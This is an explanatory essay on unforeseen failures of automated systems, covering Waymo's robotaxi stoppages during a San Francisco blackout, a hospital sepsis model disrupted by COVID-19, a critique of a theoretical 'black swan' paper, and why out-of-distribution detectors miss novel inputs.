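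Reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, the Voice of San Francisco said Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, which just over 800 of its cars had entered. The company has about 70 remote assistants. Its representative said the cars had handled the early stages of the blackout without much difficulty, and that the trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening.

A simple queue model with partly invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose each car drives for five minutes between requests, each request takes an assistant one minute, and all 70 assistants are on duty. With 300 cars in the area, about 50 are getting help at any moment, and hardly any have to wait for it. With 800 cars, the assistants can finish only 70 requests a minute, which keeps about 350 cars moving. The other 450 stand still, although no single junction has changed.

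San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure seems to count stoppages rather than individual cars, since some cars stopped more than once.

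Whether this was unexpected depends on the baseline. Waymo has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check it for dark traffic lights, but the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars had little trouble with the images themselves. The change was in the number of cars waiting for help, which no single car's cameras could show. For any one car, the backlog was close to what Boult and colleagues call an imperceptible novelty.

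Waymo's cars were in a city it served and had a rule for dark traffic lights, so it had evidently designed for them. It is unclear from Waymo's account whether it had also designed for a third of the city losing power at once. Excluding such an outage from the operational design domain (ODD) would not have helped much, because the cars were already on the road when the power failed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car waiting for remote help should continue safely or reach a safe stop, and that one that pauses in an active lane arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

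Waymo's designers had also identified dark traffic lights as a hazard in some form, since they had added the confirmation check as a precaution. The company writes that it introduced these checks early on and is now refining them "to match our current scale". The precaution seems to have become hazardous as the fleet grew. The engineers may have had good reason to put a dark traffic light in area 1 of ISO 21448, which covers known scenarios that are not hazardous. Waymo has not disclosed whether anyone had considered what would happen if too many cars sent requests at once.

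Waymo's operating history was misleading. The company reports that the strategy had worked in smaller outages, and the first hours of the blackout must have looked like another success. Experts had better reason to worry. Smith described the conditions as "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by automated vehicles, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies.

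The backlog was therefore not a black swan for Smith. It could have been one for Waymo's planners if they had never considered an overload and if delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes is serious enough to count. The available evidence doesn't show whether they had considered one, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the delay was serious enough.

After the December power outage stalled Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco, a second blackout would no longer be unexpected, but an earthquake might be. Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at traffic lights without power don't have to contact remote staff, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Roy (2025), in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, quotes Koopman's view that regulators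 should now require proof that the company can handle an earthquake. The new notifications may be an adequate response if Waymo describes the December event as "a power cut", but if it calls the event "an emergency in which hundreds of cars need help at once", it also has to plan for disasters that disrupt the communications those notifications depend on.

### The regulator and the "edge case"

People in the industry call such events *edge cases*. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* defines an edge case as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it, which combines being rare with being unforeseen. The article cites *New York Times* reports that on 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked junctions as a crowd of more than 100,000 left a fireworks show on San Francisco's waterfront. Some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours, and at least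 two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks. A lit firework under a car is perhaps an unusual thing to plan for, but the date of the crowd was known in advance.

Four days later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to developers of driverless cars (NHTSA, 2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described a pattern over several months in which driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" he wrote. He called the inability to respond to them a "functional insufficiency" and announced meetings with developers by the end of the month. He did not name any company.

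Morrison used this term from ISO 21448 to attribute the problem to the cars, not the streets. The letter has no figures on how often robotaxis meet emergency scenes, so "not rare" is an assertion. It is easy to defend for a large fleet, though, because something that is rare for each car can be routine for the company. If each car came across an emergency scene every 200 days, a fleet of 800 cars would meet four a day, and a fleet of 4,000 would meet 20.

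Even if emergency scenes were rare, they would still be expected, because every learner driver knows about making way for an ambulance. This is Morrison's stronger point, but it applies better to some scenes than to others. Emergency scenes include a fire engine parked at the kerb, but also a leaking tanker at night with a police officer waving traffic onto the pavement. A company could prepare well for emergency scenes in general and still fail to prepare for the tanker. The failure therefore looks more excusable when the scene is described in more detail.

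### COVID-19 and a sepsis alarm

The argument about COVID-19 was also about baselines. Hendrycks counts the pandemic as a black swan relative to what "most people" expected. Taleb called it a white swan and complained in 2020 that people were using his term for any bad surprise. He had warned in *The Black Swan* that a severe virus could spread across a closely connected planet. In January 2020, he, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam wrote a note urging strong early measures against the new coronavirus.

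Taleb's denial that the COVID-19 pandemic was a black swan is hard to reconcile with his view that a black swan depends on the observer. By his definition, a pandemic would be a black swan for a café owner who had never thought about pandemics and lost her business to one. His denial makes more sense as a judgement about governments and large companies, which had access to the warnings.

The pandemic also disrupted many machine-learning models that had worked well. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described one case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff about patients who might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In April 2020, the hospital switched the model off because of false alerts. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, which changed the relationship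 between fever and bacterial sepsis.

An individual patient's record may have been ordinary, since many patients in any hospital have a fever, but the share of fevers caused by bacterial sepsis had changed. The hospital was still operating in its domain, treating sick people in the same building, when a new disease arrived. The National Academies warn that this can happen in an open world.

We have to judge separately whether the pandemic was a black swan and whether the model's failure was one. An epidemiologist who had expected a pandemic for years might never have thought about a sepsis alarm. The hospital may not have foreseen this failure, but it had a committee that oversaw clinical AI and could withdraw a model that performed badly. The consequences stayed small because the hospital had planned for the model to fail, even without knowing what the cause would be.

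### Choosing the baseline afterwards

A company that wants to excuse a failure can choose a baseline that makes almost any accident unprecedented. It can compare the event with its training set, describe it in great detail, and count only what was known when the system was designed. A critic can make almost nothing unexpected by consulting everything experts have ever written, describing the event broadly, and counting everything known up to the night before. Both may be stating facts, but their conclusions are of little use for assigning responsibility if they chose their baselines after they knew what had happened.

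To fix the baseline, a company would have to list, before release, the kinds of event it has allowed for and what the system will do in each case. The list would need enough detail for an outsider to decide whether a given event belongs to one of those kinds. Otherwise the company could list something as broad as "infrastructure failure" and claim to have foreseen whatever happened.

Such entries would be much more useful with numerical limits. Waymo's could have stated how many cars its remote staff could help at once in a blackout, and how long a car may wait before leaving the traffic lane. If the first limit had been 400 cars and the company was sending 800 into the city, anyone comparing the two figures would have known before the blackout that the plan was out of date.

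Someone outside the company should hold a dated copy. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has started work on performance standards for automated vehicles. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA proposes that these standards require manufacturers to identify conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, and to demonstrate what their vehicles will do.

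No list can include events that nobody has thought of. Betschinske and colleagues explain that, to address these, ISO 21448 requires companies to define an acceptable level of remaining risk before they plan validation. The standard gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which sometimes stops a car for no reason and can cause the driver behind to run into it. These false stops must not be more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If the drivers in a country cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 250,000 of these collisions, the system must average at least 2 million kilometres between false stops.

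This criterion counts every false stop, including those with causes the engineers never imagined, so a manufacturer that exceeds the limit cannot use surprise as an excuse. But the method needs enough events to count. A backlog that blocks streets across a city may happen once in ten years, and a company could meet its limit every day until then.

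## Misjudged risks in an unchanging environment

A new crossing signal, a larger fleet and a new disease were all changes that caused trouble. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that a black swan can occur without any such change, because people can misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. They presented the paper in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It consists of definitions and theorems and reports no experiments.

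The idea resembles Aven's category of events that assessors dismissed as too improbable. Lee and colleagues add a formal definition, so readers can check its implications.

### Three versions of one world

The paper uses a standard model called a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the world is in some *state* and an agent chooses an *action*. The agent receives a *reward*, which is negative for a loss, and the world moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the rewards and probabilities never change, the process is *stationary*.

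Lee and colleagues model the same stationary world as three MDPs. The *ground MDP* represents the world as it is. The *Human MDP* represents the world as a person perceives it, with distorted rewards and probabilities. The *Human-Estimation MDP* is the person's estimate of that perceived world, based on data seen through the same distorted perception. The perception gap is the difference between the real world and the perceived one, and the estimation gap is the difference between the perceived world and the estimate.

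The distortions come from *cumulative prospect theory*, a later version of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people choose between risks. Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In prospect theory, people first distort both the values and the probabilities. The cumulative version distorts running totals of probability, so the distorted probabilities still add up to one.

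A function u converts real rewards into perceived ones. For losses, u is steep near zero and then flattens, so people exaggerate small losses and may underestimate large ones. One function that fits the paper's definition multiplies the loss by 90 and takes the square root. A loss of 10 then feels like 30, a loss of 90 feels like 90, and a loss of 1,000 feels like 300.

A second function, w, distorts probabilities. Lee and colleagues give it different shapes for gains and losses, so people in their model overweight the chance of a rare gain and underweight the chance of a rare loss.

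### A crash that seems impossible

In the paper, an event is a state together with an action. To apply Definition 4, an analyst lists all such pairs from the least to the most probable under the agent's policy. The pair at position i, with probability pᵢ and a negative reward R, is an *S-black swan* if it meets two conditions:

R − u⁻(R) < −C

w⁻(p₁ + … + pᵢ) = w⁻(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁), although 0 < pᵢ < ε

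The minus signs on u and w mark the versions for losses, and the analyst chooses C and ε. Under the first condition, the person understates the loss by more than C. A perceived loss can't be below zero, so the real loss must also be larger than C. Under the second condition, including the event doesn't raise the perceived total probability, so the person treats the event as impossible even though it has a small chance of happening.

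Suppose a courier company earns $50 on each trip, and each trip has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash that costs $1 million. The managers think a crash would cost $300,000 and has no chance of happening. If C is $100,000 and ε is 1 in 5,000, the crash is an S-black swan.

Over 10,000 trips, the managers expect to gain 500, but on average one trip will end in a crash, so the true expectation is a loss of 500. The chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In the other 37 per cent of cases, the company gains the 500 its managers expected, and they will probably take this as proof that they were right.

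Definition 4 requires both mistakes, but either one alone would lead managers to keep running the vans. Managers who knew the correct probability but still put the cost at 300 would expect to gain 200. Managers who knew the correct cost but thought a crash impossible would expect to gain 500, because the cost of an impossible event doesn't affect the expected gain. The definition excludes these managers, and would also exclude the desert car's designers, who ruled out extreme rain but surely knew how bad it is to hit a pedestrian. All of these accidents could count under the broader working definition of a black swan.

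The trip that ends in a crash comes from the same process as all the others, and a long enough record would include some crashes, so none of this involves an out-of-distribution input.

Whether an environment is unchanging depends partly on how someone models it. Lee and colleagues prove that any black swan is an S-black swan over some time interval, but that interval may be a single step, within which nothing changes. Adding information to the state can also make a changing environment stationary. The turkey's environment seemed to change on day 1,001, but if the state includes the date, the farm may follow the same rules every year.

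### When distortion changes the best choice

The paper's first theorem is about a single decision with an immediate, certain reward. The best action is the same in the real world and the distorted one, because u never reverses the order of two rewards. Someone who would rather lose 15 than 1,000 still would after the distortion. Lee and colleagues suggest that a short horizon may therefore reduce the effect of human irrationality. But a manager who decides once whether to send out a van doesn't know what the reward will be, and can still choose badly by misjudging the odds.

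Theorem 2 covers problems with many steps but only two states. If one state is better than the other, the best action is the one more likely to lead there, and distorting the probabilities doesn't change which action that is. However, the proof assumes that the agent earns nothing before the last step, and this assumption is missing from the theorem's statement. Without it, the result can fail, as it does for the courier company. That example needs only two states, "normal" and "crashed", and two actions, sending the van or keeping it in the depot. Each trip loses 0.05 on average, so the van should stay in the depot, but the managers send it because they count the immediate earnings and ignore the crash.

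The proof also assumes that people always perceive a higher probability as higher. Definition 4 violates this assumption, since a person who perceives a small probability as zero can't tell an action with a small chance of harm from a safe one.

Theorem 3 shows that with three states and two steps, misjudging probabilities can change which policy seems best, even if people perceive every reward correctly. Suppose one action always gives a reward of zero, while the other has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise gains 0.5. The second action loses about 0.5 on average, but someone who puts the chance of losing at 1 in 10,000 expects to gain about 0.4.

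Lee and colleagues conclude from these theorems that the difference between the perceived and real best policies grows with the number of states or steps, but the proofs don't establish this. Two of them show that no difference arises in special cases, and the third shows that a difference is possible in a slightly larger case.

### More data, same mistake

The paper's main result is Theorem 4. As the agent collects more data, its estimate of a policy's value converges to the value in the perceived world, but the gap between the perceived world and the real one remains.

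This happens because the agent's perception affects the data before any estimate is made. Lee and colleagues prove that a distortion of probabilities is equivalent to a relabelling of states, as if the agent had recorded some events as different ones. The courier's managers might blame each crash on the driver and leave it out of the figures for the route. After a million trips, they would estimate a profit very close to 0.05 per trip, but the route would still lose 0.05 per trip on average. Similarly, if the airport's contractor labels every black swan "no swan", ten million more photographs labelled in the same way will not correct the classifier.

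The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate become more useful as a sample grows, but only if record keepers count each event correctly when it happens.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the perception gap, up to a constant factor:

((M − B)m − Bε)(M − B)C / M²

M is the largest possible loss, B is the loss above which people's understatement exceeds C, and m is the smallest probability of any S-black swan. For the courier company, with the square-root function, M is 1,000, B is 250 and m is 1 in 10,000. The formula gives a lower bound of about 0.002 per trip, but the actual gap is 0.1. If ε were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 5,000, the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative, since the size of a gap can't be negative. Lee and colleagues state that the bound holds only under specific conditions on these quantities.

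The qualitative result follows almost directly from the assumption that perception stays fixed, and doesn't depend on this formula. An estimate based on perceived data can only approach what people perceive. In practice, a crash that costs a million dollars may well change the managers' perception.

Some evidence suggests that people react to rare losses, though not always sensibly. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between two options, A and B. Option B usually gained 1 but occasionally lost 10. People who had just chosen B switched to A 33 per cent of the time after a loss, compared with 22 per cent after a gain. But people who had just chosen A switched to B 58 per cent of the time after seeing B lose, compared with 48 per cent after seeing it gain. The language models in the experiment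 did not show this pattern, and tended to choose whichever option had just done best.

### How long until the crash

If people can correct their perceptions, they need to know how often to do so. Theorem 5 therefore asks how many steps t an agent must take to have at least a probability δ of meeting an S-black swan. The paper's answer is

t ≥ log(δ / a) / log(1 − b) + 1

where a and b are lower and upper bounds on the probability of an S-black swan at each step.

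This formula is wrong. If a and b are both 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side is about −85,000 for a 50 per cent chance, so the agent would need no steps, but for a chance of only 1 in 100,000 it would need about 23,000.

The proof contains two errors. It uses the probability that the first black swan arrives at exactly step t, which falls as t increases, when it should use the probability that one has arrived by then. It also divides an inequality by log(1 − b), which is negative, without reversing the inequality. The slides for a December 2024 talk, *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), repeat the formula but give a and b different expressions, while the paper's 2024 text prints the same expression for both.

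If the steps are independent, the probability of meeting no black swan in t steps is at most (1 − a)ᵗ. The correct condition is therefore

t ≥ log(1 − δ) / log(1 − a)

The courier company has a 50 per cent chance of at least one crash within about 6,900 trips and a 95 per cent chance within about 30,000, which agrees with the rule of three.

The paper's practical conclusion still holds after this correction. People should re-examine their beliefs more often if black swans occur more often. But to decide how often, they need a value for *a*, a lower limit on the probability of events they consider impossible. Anyone who accepted such a value would already have corrected the most important part of the mistake, so the value would probably have to come from an outsider.

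### Do people ignore rare losses?

A more basic objection is that the model used by Lee and colleagues, in which people underweight rare losses, conflicts with standard prospect theory. According to that theory, people often overweight small probabilities of losses as well as gains, which helps explain why they buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

The paper's illustration fits the standard theory better. A person has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and can buy insurance for 15. The expected loss is only 10, but Lee and colleagues say that most people would pay the 15. Under the square-root function, the premium feels like a loss of 37 and the disaster like a loss of 300. Weighted by its correct probability of 1 per cent, the disaster feels like a loss of only 3, and underweighting that probability makes the figure even smaller. People would want the insurance only if they treated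 the 1 per cent chance as more than 12 per cent.

Other functions that fit the paper's definitions give the same result, unless people switch from underweighting losses to overweighting them at some probability below 1 per cent. This is possible, since people may exaggerate a 1 per cent risk and ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk.

A formula in *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (2025) can represent either tendency. In its simplest form, a real probability p feels like

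e^(−(−ln p)^λ)

If λ is 0.8, a chance of 1 in 10,000 feels like 1 in 370. If λ is 1.2, it feels like 1 in 1.7 million. The perceived probability is still above zero, so Definition 4 would not apply, but the managers would behave the same way. They would subtract about 0.0002 from their expected profit of 0.05 per trip and carry on. A definition that included events perceived as "almost impossible" would capture the problem better.

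Lee and colleagues cite evidence of both tendencies. People in dangerous jobs who have never seen an accident may underestimate the risk, while news coverage may make the public overestimate the risk of a plane crash. The difference may come from how people learn about a danger. If an accident happens on one shift in 10,000, about 90 per cent of workers will complete 1,000 shifts without having one, but nearly everyone hears about plane crashes. The hypothesis seems more plausible for dangers that people know mainly from experience. Lee and colleagues did not measure the distortions of any real group, so their paper doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

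### Lehman Brothers and an open helmet

The paper's main real-world example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. According to Lee and colleagues, it failed within 72 hours without any precursor, and only investors' perception of it changed in that time. They note that the US government's assessment of the bank's capacity to endure losses stayed at 11.7 per cent.

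This is a doubtful example of an unchanging environment. An investment bank depends on loans that lenders can refuse to renew at short notice. When some lenders lose confidence and withdraw their money, the bank becomes weaker, which gives the others more reason to withdraw theirs. The lenders' beliefs were therefore part of the bank's environment, and those beliefs changed. The steady 11.7 per cent may mean only that nobody recalculated the figure over those three days.

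The bankruptcy also had warning signs. Bear Stearns, another investment bank, had nearly failed in March 2008, and in June Lehman reported a quarterly loss of 2.8 billion dollars. Some investors may still have thought Lehman's bankruptcy impossible, but the paper gives no evidence of how likely they thought it was.

An example in the paper's appendix fits the hypothesis better. In May 1961, Victor Prather went up in a balloon to 113,720 feet to test a space suit. After landing in the sea, he opened the faceplate of his helmet to breathe fresh air. He slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, the suit filled, and he drowned. An open suit would have filled with water just as easily before the flight, so the danger had not changed. Lee and colleagues say that the planners had underestimated it because opening the faceplate seemed a minor detail. Even here, it's hard to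 know whether the planners thought the accident was impossible, thought it was unlikely, or never considered it.

### States that nobody listed

Lee and colleagues leave methods for correcting perception to future work, but argue that existing ways of training cautious agents are inadequate. An agent that prepares for the worst case may be too cautious. It would keep the courier's van in the depot even if each trip earned 0.20, enough to outweigh the risk of a crash. They also object to measuring risk by the variance of returns, arguing that rare events hardly affect it. In the courier example, however, the crash accounts for all the variance. Variance calculated from the company's records would miss this risk only if no crash had happened yet.

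In the talk, Lee and colleagues advise engineers to overestimate the probability of dangerous events that never appear in the training data. They also propose looking for policies that benefit from change, which Taleb calls antifragile. Lee lists a later position paper with co-author Ming Jin whose title urges AI safety to "embrace an antifragile perspective".

The paper assumes that a person's list of states is the same as the real one. If the person can't perceive a state, Lee and colleagues add it to the list and set the probability of reaching it to zero. Their model therefore treats an event nobody imagined the same way as one people considered and dismissed. This works in a mathematical model, where both lists are known, but engineers can't raise their estimate of an event's probability if they haven't thought of the event.

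This step also conflicts with Definition 4, which requires the person to understate the loss. Lee and colleagues give the added state its true reward, so the person does not understate the loss. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes unknown unknowns, the only events that Ale and colleagues accept as real black swans.

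## Why detectors miss inputs nobody anticipated

An *OOD detector* raises an alarm when an input looks unlike a system's training data. Engineers don't have to describe the danger beforehand, so a detector can catch some unknown unknowns, provided that they show up in the sensor data. In tests, however, detectors work much better on some kinds of novel input than on others, and engineers can't choose which kinds a system will encounter.

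### From a photograph to an alarm

Most detectors build on a trained classifier. Suppose the airport's engineers retrain theirs to choose between "swan", "goose" and "no bird". The network reduces the 120,000 values of a photograph to a few hundred numbers, called *features*. Each feature responds to some pattern in the picture, such as a long curved neck. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each label, called the label's *logit*. The classifier chooses the label with the highest logit.

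The detector computes one score from the features or the logits and compares it with a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using only normal photographs. For example, they might pick a value that 950 out of 1,000 photographs kept out of training pass. The detector will then raise a false alarm on about 5 per cent of normal photographs.

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*. The softmax formula converts the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to one:

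pₖ = e^(fₖ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + …)

The detector flags a photograph if the largest of these probabilities is low. With logits of 6 for "swan", 2 for "goose" and 1 for "no bird", the largest probability is about 0.98, so the photograph would probably pass.

The *energy* score uses only the sum at the bottom of that formula:

E = −log(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + …)

A high energy is suspicious. The photograph above has an energy of −6.0. Another photograph, with logits of 1, −3 and −4, has the same maximum softmax probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. But its energy is higher, at −1.0, which suggests that it contains few of the patterns the network has learned to recognise.

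A distance score ignores the logits and works with the features. For each label, the engineers average the features of the training photographs to find a centre, μ. They also compute a covariance matrix, S, which records how much the features vary and how far they vary together. If z is the list of features of a new photograph, its squared *Mahalanobis distance* from the centre is

(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

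The score is the distance to the nearest centre. The matrix S converts each difference from the centre into units of normal variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, a photograph that is 3 away from the centre on the first and 4 on the second has a squared distance of (3/1)² + (4/4)² = 9 + 1 = 10.

The airport's original classifier gave the photograph of the zoo's black swan a probability of 0.02 for "swan" and therefore 0.98 for "no swan". The softmax score is the larger of the two, 0.98, so the detector would pass the photograph as normal.

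### Training on sample outliers

These three scores leave the classifier as it is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, contrasts such methods with ones that retrain the model. In *outlier exposure*, the engineers collect some sample outliers and train the network to minimise

average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the training set + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over the outliers

The function ℓ penalises predictions that differ from a target. The target for a training example x is the correct label y, and the target for an outlier x′ is u, which gives every label the same probability. The number α sets how much the outliers count. After training, the network should give all labels roughly equal probability for any input that resembles the sampled outliers.

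Li and colleagues tried this with a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The network became better at detecting new classes in most tests, but not at detecting handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the photographs the researchers had used as outliers. The training also lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of inputs, so its accuracy in classifying familiar objects in altered conditions fell by more than 10 per cent.

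Engineers could instead add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The National Academies call the idea of collecting novel inputs "paradoxical". Once engineers have an example of a new thing, they will usually want to train the main model on it, and then it is no longer new.

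### Measuring success

Researchers usually report a detector's *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A system in use has only one threshold, so researchers also report the *false positive rate at 95 per cent*, or FPR95, which has two meanings. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal inputs pass, and report the share of outliers that also pass. Others set it so that the detector catches 95 per cent of outliers, and report the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. An FPR95 of 60 per cent therefore means that the detector misses most outliers under the first definition, and that it wrongly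 flags most normal inputs under the second.

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Detectors using scores based on logits, including softmax and energy, had an average FPR95 of over 60 per cent, which means they missed most of the outliers when set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of normal photographs.

Results were worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 96 per cent of the time on familiar material. On two other collections of sentence pairs, the detectors missed more than 95 per cent and more than 92 per cent of the inputs, respectively. A program that flagged 5 per cent of inputs at random would miss 95 per cent. However, the first collection has simpler sentences for the same task, so many users would not want the model to reject those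 inputs.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long et al., 2024) found that most detectors get significantly better at catching outliers as the meaning of the images moves further from the training classes. Some also flagged familiar objects if the style or background had changed too much.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) reports results for two sets of 1,000 unfamiliar classes, an easy one and a hard one with classes closer to those in ImageNet-1K. The largest logit, the best score on the easy set, had an AUROC of 0.82 there and 0.73 on the hard set. If the scores of normal inputs and outliers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal inputs would catch about 36 per cent of the easy outliers and 22 per cent of the hard ones.

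In a very hard case, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Outliers that look nothing like the training classes can also go undetected. Every logit score that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet models did about as well as chance at detecting pictures of striped textures.

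### One real alarm in 5,300

Even a detector far better than these would raise mostly false alarms if novel inputs were rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of novel inputs and flags 5 per cent of normal ones, and one input in 100,000 is novel. For every 100,000 inputs, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms and an average of 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 5,300 would be real. If it caught only 40 per cent of novel inputs, about one alarm in 12,500 would be real.

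A car that takes ten images a second records 100,000 in under three hours. It would get a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it could not brake for each one. The airport's camera takes 500 photographs a day, which means 25 false alarms a day and one novelty every 200 days. A staff member could easily check 25 photographs a day, but after some 5,000 false alarms she might not be looking carefully when the novelty arrived.

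Engineers can choose a stricter threshold, but the detector then misses more novelties. If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with a threshold strict enough to make half of its alarms real would catch only about 6 per cent of novelties.

Detectors might do better by combining images. A strange vehicle stays in view for several seconds, so the car could wait for five flagged images in a row. If each normal image had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a run of five would start at any given image about once in 3 million times. The real improvement would be much smaller because consecutive images are nearly the same, and a reflection in a puddle that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next four.

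Most genuinely new inputs are also harmless. If one in 100 of them could lead to an accident, only about one alarm in 530,000 would warn of a possible accident.

### Features the task did not need

Much of the difficulty arises because deep-learning systems learn to represent only those aspects of an image that the training task requires, which is why the National Academies describe them as "lazy". A network trained to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks can rely on fur, ears and legs. It need not learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, so a dog can produce almost the same features as a cat, and no score calculated from those features can recover the difference.

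Dietterich and Guyer propose a more specific explanation, the *familiarity hypothesis*, which holds that detectors based on logits succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. The network has no feature for cargo tricycles, but a cargo tricycle still gets a suspicious score because it lacks the features of a car, a lorry or a bus.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a photograph of a known class activated about ten features above a certain level, while a photograph of an unknown class activated about six. This fits the hypothesis, but some of those features might respond to the background.

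To check, Dietterich and Guyer took photographs in which the main object had already been outlined, and blurred only that object. If a feature's value fell, the feature depended at least partly on the object. They then gave the network photographs of objects from unknown classes and worked out which features had lowered the logits. In the photograph with the most anomalous score, about 83 per cent of the drop in the logits came from features that normally respond to a known object and count in favour of its class. Across all 857 photographs of unknown objects, such features accounted for almost all the variation in the score.

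The hypothesis also predicts two kinds of error. If something hides part of a familiar object, the familiar features disappear and the detector should raise a false alarm. Dietterich and Guyer imitated this with their blurred photographs, and the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. If a new object stands beside a familiar one, the familiar one activates its usual features and the detector should miss the new one. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately, but that works only if the program that locates objects finds the new one.

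Dietterich and Guyer mention a parallel in animals, a 1970 experiment in which researchers raised kittens among either vertical or horizontal stripes. The cats later seemed almost blind to lines in the direction they had never seen. A cat raised among vertical stripes would chase an upright rod but ignore it when someone turned it on its side.

### Answers to a different question

Li and colleagues think common detectors fail because they don't measure what engineers want to know, which is whether an input came from another distribution. A softmax score measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to choose, and a distance score measures how unusual the features are.

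A classifier shown an ordinary photograph of a swan beside a goose may give each label a probability of about 0.5, because either answer is reasonable. The detector will then flag a normal scene as an outlier. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate such photographs from real outliers, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Distance scores are also weakened by features that are irrelevant to a particular novelty, as most features are. Li and colleagues selected the combinations of features that best separated normal photographs from one set of outliers. Using only those combinations raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but made detection worse on other sets of outliers. Tuning a detector on known outliers may therefore make it worse at detecting unanticipated ones.

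Detectors that model the inputs themselves, instead of classifying them, can also miss unfamiliar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) analysed why a model trained on other photographs assigned higher probability densities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures like those it was trained on. The paper showed that for one family of models this would happen whatever parameter values training produced. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the pixels instead of what the pictures showed.

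Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to models estimating the distribution poorly. Li and colleagues argue that a better estimate would not necessarily improve detection, and their simplest example does not involve a neural network.

Suppose normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal values gives higher outlier scores to values farther from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly centres the normal values far below 0 gives higher scores to larger values, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The wrong model detects these outliers better because its error happens to be in the direction away from them. If the outliers were centred on −2, its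 AUROC would be about 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be about 0.86. The best detector depends on where the outliers are, and the normal data contain no information about that.

### What theory rules out

Zhang and colleagues also prove that without assumptions about the possible outliers, no method can guarantee better results than guessing. Any detector that accepts some inputs would fail completely if all the outliers were like the inputs it accepts.

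In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a program can learn to detect outliers from normal data alone, meaning that its results approach the best possible as the data grow. They showed that no program can do this for every possible pair of normal and outlier distributions if the two can overlap, and that ruling out overlap is often not enough. They extended this work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

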